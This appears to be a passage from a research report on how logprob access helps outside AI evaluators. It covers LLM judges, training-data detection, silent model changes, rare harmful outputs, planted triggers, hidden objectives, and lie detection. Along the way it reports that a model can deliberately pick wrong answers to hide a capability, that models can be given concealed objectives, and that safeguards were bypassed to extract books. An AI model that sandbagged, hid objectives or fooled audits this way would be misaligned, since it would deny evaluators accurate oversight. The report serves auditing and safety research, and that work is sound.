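The direct comparison used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the flagship models that still returned logprobs. They judged 17 machine-written summaries of each of 100 documents for consistency, coherence and relevance. Human experts had rated the same summaries, and they agreed with one another much more about consistency (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about relevance (0.40). On the more subjective questions, G-Eval's scores were more reliable than stated confidence with the two older models, but less reliable with the two GPT-5 models. Stated confidence also agreed more closely with the experts with each successive model, while G-Eval's agreement rose and fell.

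Hsiao measured calibration in a separate experiment, where ten models checked 2,700 claims against source documents. The full prompt reduced every model's calibration error, for example from 8.0% to 4.1% for GPT-4o and from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4. It lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 2.4 points but did not lower the accuracy of the GPT-5 models. Nearly all the improvement in calibration came from the warning about overconfidence. The warning may just make models state lower confidence, which would improve the calibration of any overconfident model without telling the tester more about which answers are wrong.

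This is decent evidence that a tester can do without logprobs when using a recent GPT model as a judge. But the comparison with logprobs covers only four models from one company and three questions about summaries. The calibration figures compare one way of stating confidence with another. With the full prompt, the GPT-5 models were less well calibrated than the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Hsiao excludes coding, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, which make up much of capability testing.

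A second study suggests that a short list of logprobs can be as good as the full distribution. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions with "YES" or "NO". The score was the probability of "YES" divided by the combined probability of "YES" and "NO". When they kept only the 20 most likely tokens, as a commercial interface might, the AUROC changed by less than 0.0001 in every case. At most 7 of 4,883 judgements had neither "YES" nor "NO" among those 20 tokens.

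Removing logprobs altogether did much more damage. The table shows how well the judge separated right solutions from wrong ones when Gulati and Wunder used only its written verdict and when they used the verdict's probability.

| Judge | Problems | AUROC, written verdict | AUROC, probability of "YES" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K (school level) | 0.703 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 |
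| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH (competition level) | 0.602 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 |

Asking for the verdict many times would recover some of this, but small differences in probability would take a lot of samples to detect. Between 68% and 96% of the probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, so much of the ranking depends on differences such as 0.99 versus 0.999. In 100 samples, a tester would expect one "NO" at 0.99 and probably none at 0.999. Gulati and Wunder did not test stated confidence, which might do better than a bare verdict. The models they tested are also far smaller than the ones that developers restrict.

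The cap of 20 does little harm here because the prompt allows only two answers, and both are nearly always at the top of the list. An evaluator can score a supplied sentence only if each of its tokens is on the list at its own position. Rewording the test as a yes-or-no question doesn't always help. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, this substitute distinguished high-scoring cases from low-scoring ones on GPT-4o-mini but not on GPT-4o. Neither study covers answers that a model almost never gives, which are usually too improbable to appear on a list of 20.

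## Can probabilities show what a model was trained on and which model is being served?

Evaluators often need to check a developer's claims that a benchmark or private document wasn't in the training data and that an interface serves the model it names. A model trained on a benchmark will get a misleadingly high score on it, and a score becomes useless if the provider quietly replaces the model that was tested. Probabilities help with both checks, but they are far more reliable for detecting a changed model than for identifying a training document.

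### How likelihood tests work

Training raises the probability that a model gives to the texts it learns from. Membership inference uses this effect to guess whether a particular text was in the training data. In the simplest version, the loss test, the tester averages the logprobs that the model gives to the text's tokens and flags the text as likely training data if the average is above a threshold.

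Easy words dominate this average, because a model predicts them well in any text. Min-K% therefore uses only the least predictable tokens. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, give its score as

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{i \in E} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $E$ contains the K% of tokens with the lowest logprobs. If K is 20, only two tokens of a ten-token sentence count. These might be a rare surname and an odd turn of phrase, which a model is unlikely to predict well unless it has seen the sentence before.

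A low logprob can also mean that many different words would have fitted. A later version, Min-K%++, corrects for this by standardising each token's logprob before averaging the lowest K%:

$$s_i = \frac{\log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logprob over all the tokens the model could have drawn at that position, weighted by their probabilities. In the four-token model, $\mu$ is −0.948 and $\sigma$ is 0.785, so "Sydney" scores −0.63 and "Perth" scores −3.17. Calculating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ requires the full distribution, but a provider could calculate them and return only those two numbers with each logprob.

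Some texts, such as legal boilerplate, are easy for any model to predict. A tester can allow for this by subtracting the logprob that a reference model gives to the same text. If the audited model averages −0.6 per token and a similar model that was not trained on the text averages −1.3, the gap is some evidence that the audited model was trained on it. In the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), the tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group's scores are closer to the audited model's score.

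For benchmarks, Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 that needs no reference model. The questions in a benchmark file usually have no natural order, so a model that never saw the file has no reason to prefer the published one. In a simple form of the test, the tester scores the whole file in its published order and in $m$ random orders, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random orders that score at least as high}}{m + 1}$$

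If the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to each of 99 random orders, $p$ is 0.01, which is good evidence that the model was trained on the file. The test misses contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training or if the training data included them only one at a time, from other websites.

| Test | What the interface must return | What else the tester needs |
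|---|---|---|
| Loss, Min-K% | Logprob of each supplied token | Similar texts known to be unseen, to set the threshold |
| Min-K%++ | Full distribution at each position, or its $\mu$ and $\sigma$ | The same |
| Reference model | Logprob of each supplied token | A similar model that did not see the text |
| LiRA | Logprob of each supplied token | Many reference models trained for the purpose |
| Order test | Logprob of each supplied token | The benchmark file in its published order |

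All of these tests depend on text scoring, so outsiders can't run them on OpenAI's or Anthropic's newest models.

### How often they are right

Even with full access, the simple tests barely work on data from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that such tests did little better than guessing on models of up to 12 billion parameters. They attributed this mainly to models training on most pretraining texts only once or a few times, and to the frequent overlap between texts inside and outside the training data. Niu and colleagues got a similar result on scientific papers with Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose training data is public. The AUROC was 0.534 for the loss test and 0.544 for Min-K%, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

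The stronger attacks of 2025 did better, but still could not reliably show whether a particular text was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, with reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack succeeded, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), which covers machine learning models in general, concludes that earlier work overstated LiRA's effectiveness. It recommends using the scores to rank texts by how likely they are to be training data, rather than to identify a few as members.

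Niu and colleagues improve on the simple tests by combining several of them and splitting long documents into chunks. They compare each chunk's combined score with those of chunks from unseen documents, which gives a p-value, and merge the $J$ p-values of a document into one score:

$$T = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \cot(\pi p_j)$$

The cotangent is zero at $p = 0.5$ and very large when $p$ is near zero. If one chunk of eight has a p-value of 0.001 and the others 0.5, $T$ is about 40, although the average p-value is an unremarkable 0.44. A few memorised passages can therefore reveal that a document was in the training data, even if its other passages show no sign of memorisation. The table compares the method with simpler tests. The last column gives the share of training documents the method finds when it wrongly flags 1% of the others.

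| Documents and training | Simpler test (AUROC) | Combined method (AUROC) | Found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, pretraining | Min-K%: 0.544 | 0.755 | 15.6% |
| Synthetic web text, ten rounds of fine-tuning | Reference model: 0.807 | 0.848 | 15.2% |
| Medical questions and answers, two rounds of fine-tuning | Reference model: 0.781 | 0.970 | 53.5% |

An existing test that adds context before the text had already reached 0.935 on the medical records, so the last result is partly due to the data.

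A false-alarm rate of 1% is still too high if few of the candidates were in the training data. If 100 of 10,000 papers were in it, the method would correctly flag about 16 of them, but it would also flag 99 papers that were not.

It is easier to detect that a collection of papers includes training data than to identify which papers were used. When half of the papers in a collection were training data, Niu and colleagues detected something unusual in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100. When they also had to name the training papers, with an average of at most 10% of those named being wrong, they found fewer than a tenth of them. A publisher could therefore show that a developer had probably used its journals without being able to say which articles.

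Besides logprobs, the method needs some documents that the developer confirms it trained on, and others that it did not train on but that otherwise resemble the documents being tested. Recent publications are certain to be unseen, but they differ from older ones in subject and style. In one of the paper's data sets, the supposed training texts are classic books published by 2021 and the unseen ones are books published in 2023, so a test could do well just by telling old books from new ones. An evaluator who gets logprobs should therefore also ask the developer for a random sample of documents held back from training.

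The medical result shows why a developer might refuse to provide text scoring. Anyone with text scoring, the original model and some labelled records can use the same test to learn whether a particular patient's question was in the fine-tuning data. This is a good reason to deny text scoring to anonymous users of a model fine-tuned on private records. It is a much weaker reason for a general model whose training data included a document once among trillions of tokens.

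### Measuring memorised books

Testers can more easily establish whether a model can reproduce a text than whether the text was in its training data. They give the model a short passage from a book and add up the logprobs of the book's next 50 tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.97, the model will write the whole continuation in 22% of attempts. At 0.90, it will do so about once in 194 attempts, and at 0.80, about once in 70,000. Only text scoring is likely to reveal the last case.

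*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) used this approach and found that most models had not memorised most books. However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including the first Harry Potter book and *1984*.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models using only the models' text output. They asked each model to continue a book's opening and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced about 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced some whole books nearly word for word, but only after the team bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, and the team recovered only about 4%.

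A book reproduced in a model's output is stronger evidence that the model was trained on it than any probability, because it doesn't rely on a statistical argument. A refusal is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 may have memorised less than the other models, or it may have memorised the book and have better safeguards. Measuring the probability it assigns to the book's text would distinguish these explanations, but GPT-4.1 returns logprobs only for text it generates.

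### Detecting silent changes

After an evaluator tests a model, the provider may serve a different one under the same name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives several real cases. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks in 2025 and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

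Logprobs make such changes very cheap to detect. In the method that Chauvin and colleagues call logprob tracking, the tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and records the top logprobs. To reduce the noise, the tester repeats this several times and averages the logprob of each token. The difference between two dates is

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i \right|$$

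where $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{b}_i$ are token $i$'s average logprobs on each date and $n$ is the number of tokens seen. If a token is missing from one response's list, the tester uses the lowest logprob on that list. Suppose two tokens average −0.44 and −1.44 in March, and −0.50 and −1.30 in June. $S$ is then 0.10. To find out whether this is just noise, the tester mixes all the responses, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often the groups differ by at least 0.10.

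Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, or the removal of about one weight in a thousand. The costs below are for hourly checks over a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
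| Algebra benchmark | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Answers of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

All three methods performed poorly with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one small model, an ordinary step changed the weights about 3,000 times as much as a LoRA step.

The team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, since the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The method detects a change without identifying its cause, which could be the weights, a hidden prompt or the hardware, so an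 evaluator still has to decide whether to repeat the expensive tests.

### Detecting changes from text alone

B3IT, the method in the 2026 paper, largely removes the need for logprobs on many interfaces. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At a temperature near zero, tiny changes to the model greatly change how often each token appears. If the two logits are equal, each token appears half of the time. If a small update moves them 0.05 apart, then at a temperature of 0.01 one token becomes $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as the other. The tester sends random short prompts three times each, keeps five whose answers differ across repeats, and later checks whether those answers still differ.

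B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year, and 0.87 when detecting a single step of fine-tuning. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the test sets differed, but B3IT came close to logprob tracking in its own comparison. It found suitable prompts for about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints, while only 23% of the endpoints in the earlier survey returned logprobs. In 23 days of monitoring, it flagged 8 of 53 endpoints, including the one that Together AI had redirected.

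For most models, then, losing logprobs costs a monitor about two dollars a year. But B3IT, the cheap text-only method, is least likely to work on the most capable closed models, which matter more to safety evaluators. It needs a temperature near zero, which the newest Claude models reject. It also needs the first token the model writes, and it failed on two gpt-oss endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra is likely to cause the same problem because it always reasons before answering.

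### Checking which model is being served

Change detection can't show that the first model measured was the right one. From the start, a provider that hosts open-weight models might serve a cheaper substitute or a quantised version, which stores the weights in fewer bits.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that text alone was poor evidence of such changes. Classifiers that easily told different models apart did no better than guessing when distinguishing a model from its quantised version, and were right only about half of the time. Quantisation also barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its quantised version scored 77.8%. A test that compared samples of text lost nearly all its power to detect a substitute model when only a fifth of the answers came from it.

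Cai and colleagues judged logprobs to be the strongest evidence of which model is being served, short of special hardware, but not accurate enough on their own. The tester needs a copy of the real model to compare with, and even the same model gives slightly different values on different hardware. A dishonest provider could also recognise the tester's prompts and answer only those with the real model.

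An auditor who has the weights can now do without the provider's logprobs. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, collects 200 ordinary answers and scores them with a local copy of the advertised model. It standardises each token's logprob much as Min-K%++ does, adds up the standardised values for each answer, and counts the answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to produce. Before counting, it adjusts for the provider's temperature, so that an honest provider with unusual settings isn't wrongly flagged.

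The requests for one audit cost less than $0.16. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, *API-TAIL* detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier tests, including the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), never did under the same rules. But *API-TAIL* missed the substitute every time when it was the previous Qwen release of the same size, served by Qwen's own developer with default settings. Using only the top 20 tokens instead of full distributions also reduced its detection rate on long answers by 62 percentage points. The auditor can compute full distributions for Qwen or Gemma, but not for GPT-6 or Claude.

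### Signatures in the logits

A closed model can still be identified by its logits, because they all lie in the subspace that the extraction attack recovers. In the four-token model, if the logits of "Canberra" and "Sydney" are 3 and 2 above that of "Perth", the logit of "Melbourne" must be 1 above that of "Perth". If an interface returned a difference of 1.5 instead, another model must have produced the logits.

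Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2024 that this signature can distinguish versions of a model saved at nearby points in training. One full output from a small Pythia model fitted the subspace of the version that produced it, but not those of the versions saved just before and after. If a model's logits change but its subspace doesn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers, whereas a change in the subspace too means the last layer is different. An evaluator could use this distinction, which logprob tracking can't make, to decide how much to retest.

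This signature is easy to forge, because anyone who extracts the subspace can invent logprobs that lie in it. The ellipsoid within the subspace is much harder to copy. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) estimate that the queries alone would cost about $150,000 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, and that the calculation for a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years. Someone who already knows the ellipsoid needs only one full output to check against it. The check distinguished four open models by several orders of magnitude, and also distinguished the final version of one from the version saved just before it.

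They suggest that a developer could give the ellipsoid to a trusted third party. If a user later complained about a harmful answer and the developer denied producing it, the third party could check the logprobs without seeing the prompt or the rest of the model. An evaluator could use the same arrangement to confirm that the public interface serves the model the evaluator tested. But the third party would have to hold the last layer's weights, the same weights the extraction attack steals. Someone could also splice together genuine outputs from different answers, so the check proves that the model produced each distribution but not that it wrote the whole text.

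Both signatures need logprobs for thousands of tokens at a single position. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) show in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that the order in which a model ranks its tokens also identifies it, even without the logprobs, because a short hidden vector can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible orders. They prove that constructing another last layer that allows the same orders is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method for doing it. But the list must still be long. In the one ranking they tested from Olmo 3 8B, which has 4,096 hidden dimensions, it took the top 2,481 tokens to rule out the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, while current commercial interfaces list at most 20.

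## Do probabilities help to find rare, hidden or deceptive behaviour?

An evaluator who knows which model a provider serves still has to find its rare misbehaviour. Probabilities help most when the evaluator can write down the bad output in advance, and less when the behaviour can take many forms. For hidden objectives and lies, the best evidence so far comes from examining the model's internals.

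### Rare outputs

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some question with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ independent samples contain no harmful answer is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than $p$, an evaluator needs enough clean samples to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a model gives harmful answers at a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 samples without a single harmful answer. Measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of the rate takes about 10 million samples, of which about 100 would be harmful. A person or program must judge every sample. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls the number of samples needed for tight bounds on such rates prohibitive.

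Real tests are often much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the formula above, its true misgrading rate could still be as high as 1 in 930.

A small test can miss widespread failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

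With text scoring, an evaluator can get the probability of one answer in a single pass, but most harmful answers can be worded in many ways. If a model has 1,000 ways of giving the same dangerous instruction, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million, it gives the instruction once in 100,000 times. The probability of one wording is therefore only a lower bound on how often the model behaves that way, and in this example it is 1,000 times too low.

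### Forecasting the worst prompts

Even a lower bound can be useful for comparing prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such bounds to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each prompt, they computed the probability that the model under test would reply with one fixed sentence of harmful instructions.

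Much of the risk comes from the few worst prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. For large $n$, the forecast assumes that

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

and fits $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula has it shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. One prompt in 10,000 should then reach about 0.002, and one in 100,000 about 0.017. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably show no failures, but a deployment 100 times larger would probably include a prompt that works about once in 60 tries.

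Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst prompt were that close. The method underestimated the worst prompt's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

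The team also tested whether the forecasts hold when answers count regardless of their exact wording. They sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. The method can therefore work without logprobs, but it then requires at least a million sampled answers instead of 10,000 scoring passes. Anthropic can use either approach, while outside evaluators who use Claude's public interface can only use sampling.

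These forecasts assume that the deployed model will be used much like it was in the test. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the method usually predicts too many failures, which is the safer mistake. The method predicts too few if the test set misses a rare kind of prompt that often causes failures, such as a new trick for getting around the safeguards. Neither logprobs nor more samples from the same prompts would reveal that gap.

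### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling handles the many wordings of a harmful answer by collecting them from a model that gives them often. The evaluator draws $k$ answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from a less safe model and estimates the original model's rate as

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $p$ is the original model's probability for the answer, $q$ is the less safe model's, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the less safe model gives 100 harmful answers in 1,000 samples, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then $100 \times 0.0001 / 1{,}000$, or 1 in 100,000.

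Angell and colleagues made their less safe models by activation steering. They averaged a model's activations separately over safe and unsafe examples, then added the difference to its hidden states while it generated text. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

Steering requires access to activations, but the formula needs only the two probabilities of each answer. Angell and colleagues mention that prompting can also make a model less safe. An evaluator could sample answers under a prompt that encourages harm, then score the same answers under the ordinary prompt. This would require text scoring but not access to the model's weights. It would work only if the encouraged answers resembled the harmful ones that the model gives unprompted, since the formula can't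 account for failures that never appear in the sample.

### Amplifying what training changed

Developers often train a model to stop doing something, which makes the behaviour too rare to count. Logit-difference amplification reverses that change and exaggerates it. Aranguri and McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire introduced the technique in 2025. If $M$ is the version before the training and $N$ the version after it, the amplified probability of token $u$ is given by

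$$\log p_\alpha(u) = \log p_M(u) + \alpha\,\bigl[\log p_M(u) - \log p_N(u)\bigr] - \log Z$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the earlier version and −1 gives the later one. Values above 0 go beyond the earlier version, away from the training.

If $M$ is the four-token model and training lowers the logit of "Perth" from −1 to −2, its probability falls from 0.032 to 0.012. An evaluator would hardly notice this change in samples. With $\alpha = 4$, the logit of "Perth" becomes $-1 + 4 \times 1 = 3$ and its probability 0.644, so it appears in most samples.

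Reversing the direction brings out behaviour that training added. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes this as the technique's original use. *Diff Mining* (2026), a paper on using logit differences to reveal the aims of fine-tuning, cites a section on the technique in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic appears to have tried it on its own models.

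Amplification alone shows what a model might do, but not how often it does it. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimated Qwen 3 4B's failure rate by mixing its logits with those of a less safe variant. They measured failures at several mixing strengths and extrapolated the trend to the original model. Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, needs judged samples at only one strength.

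The main example is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to compare secret passwords safely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the password. Neither the original nor the trained version typically fails in 2,000 samples. ALE sets the amplification strength, $\alpha$, by measuring how far the amplified probabilities have moved from the original version's, which requires no judging. This gave $\alpha = 4.5$, at which 124 of 1,024 samples failed.

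ALE then computes how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with $\alpha$. It gets this slope, $s$, from the token probabilities of the failed samples, and follows a straight line back to the strength of interest, $\beta$:

$$\hat{P}(\beta) = \hat{P}(\alpha^*)\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)s}$$

Here $\alpha^*$ is the chosen strength. If the slope were 1.5, a failure rate of 12% at a strength of 4.5 would imply a rate of about 3 in 100,000 for the trained version, which is at −1.

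Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 such estimates against direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Some of the rates were below 1 in 10,000. Each batch needed about 1,000 judged samples and a larger number that did not need judging. The two worst estimates were about one-eighth and five times the true rate. Importance sampling on the same batches was often more accurate, but in one case its estimate was only 1.3% of the true rate because the amplified model had never written the programs that made up the real failures. The evidence is good but covers only one small model writing short pieces of code, and the line is not guaranteed to stay straight in other settings.

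This method needs only logits, not weights or activations, but it needs the full distributions of both versions at every step. Amplification can raise a token from far down the list, so a top-20 output might leave out the tokens that matter. The evaluator also needs an earlier version of the model, which is usually less safe and which a developer may not want to share.

### Planted triggers and hidden objectives

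A model with a planted trigger behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. Guessing the phrase is impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ phrases of three tokens. With logprobs, an evaluator can search for it by changing one token at a time and keeping the changes that make the bad output more likely. This works only if the evaluator can guess what the bad output is and a partly correct phrase already makes it a little more likely.

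An evaluator with the weights can also use gradients to choose which changes to try, but the search can still fail on tiny models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often random inputs make a chosen token the most likely next one. On small models, searching for inputs that produce the token worked better than extrapolating from a distribution fitted to the logits, and both worked better than plain sampling. The search also uses importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs that are likely to produce the token and then corrects for the oversampling (Alignment Research Center, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*).

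*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion on models with one, two and four layers. For the rarest tokens, the search, which had full access to the model, often found no input that produced them, so it estimated their probability as zero. The paper's own method uses activations to estimate the probability without finding the input that triggers the output. It splits a rare event into a chain of likelier ones. For example, nine steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each make an event of 1 in a billion. If a search with full access fails on a four-layer model, logprobs alone are unlikely to expose a well-hidden trigger in a frontier model.

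A hidden objective is even harder to find, because the evaluator doesn't know which output to score. In a 2025 auditing game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had teams investigate a model with an objective that its makers had concealed. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team with only an interface did not. This is evidence that ordinary access can be too little, but it doesn't show whether logits would have helped, or whether the first team succeeded because of the weights or the training data.

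### Can more queries replace access?

A November 2026 study by Goyal, Cen and Ho comes closest to measuring how much each level of access helps an auditor. They simulated three kinds of audit and varied the auditor's access to the model, number of queries and computing power. The auditor in each simulation is a small neural network called a probe, and its size represents computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's outputs. Higher levels add the logits or logprobs, then the hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the output. Goyal and colleagues ran every combination of resources 64 times.

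The first audit measured a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. It covered 1,650 small classifiers, each making a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and with large probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This is unsurprising, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs and the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

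In the second audit, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this test. The probe did no better than chance when it had only the predictions, with an AUROC of 0.50 however many queries it had. The logit added 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added another 0.05, perhaps because it retains more information about the input the developer actually used.

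Logits were more useful for detecting fraud when the developer cheated carelessly. In the main test, the false answer came from an input with a logit of similar size. Goyal and colleagues also tried dropping this precaution and using the nearest input with the opposite prediction. That input's logit was usually close to zero, and the logit alone was enough to detect the fraud almost perfectly. Logits may therefore catch a careless developer, but one who knows the test can choose false answers that are much harder to detect.

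The third audit, the most relevant to language models, tested whether the probe could detect lies by Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Each model was told either to answer honestly or to deceive, and then judged whether simple statements were true. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives the largest probe's AUROC, averaged over the four models.

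| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.698 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Text and logprobs | 0.727 | 0.871 | 0.904 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer closest to the output | 0.924 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.941 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

Logprobs add 0.03 to 0.04 to the score from text alone, while the hidden layer closest to the output adds 0.13 on average across all settings. More transcripts can make up for missing logprobs, since 3,000 transcripts without them give nearly as high a score as 1,000 with them. But even 3,000 transcripts with logprobs can't make up for the missing hidden layer, as they reach 0.90, while the probe reaches 0.92 with the hidden layer and only 100 transcripts.

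The benefit of logprobs also varies between models. With 3,000 transcripts, they add 0.085 for Mistral, 0.038 for Llama, 0.029 for Qwen and only 0.007 for Gemma. Most commercial interfaces would supply less information than the probe had. Its eight numbers for each reply included the average and maximum entropy of the next-token distribution, which an evaluator can't calculate exactly from the logprobs of only the top 20 tokens.

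Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With full access and all the transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Logprobs did better than full access on one kind of lie, in which a user states a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question about weapons or cyberattacks, and the model deliberately picks a wrong letter.

| Model | Text | Text and logprobs | Full access |
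|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.411 | 0.570 | 0.492 |
| Mistral | 0.455 | 0.558 | 0.471 |
| Qwen | 0.530 | 0.762 | 0.743 |

For Llama and Mistral, logprobs gave better results than any other level of access. For Qwen, the hidden layer closest to the output did slightly better than logprobs, scoring 0.776. Goyal and colleagues suggest that eight general numbers carry over to new lies more easily than hidden states do, because a probe trained on hidden states may learn details specific to the old lies. This kind of lie resembles a model failing a test on purpose to hide a dangerous capability, which is a serious problem for evaluators. But the Llama and Mistral scores of 0.56 and 0.57 are barely better than guessing, so only the Qwen result would be of much practical use.

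The use of instructed lies may also make hidden layers look more useful than they are. In one example, Llama claims that Bishkek is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. A capable language model could tell from the text that this is false, but the text probe received only a compressed count of the words and had no general knowledge to check them against. Goyal and colleagues treat each score as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources. They also computed the logprobs and hidden states with the instruction to deceive still in the model's input. A probe trained on that data may therefore have learned to detect traces of the instruction, which would be absent when a model lies without being told to.

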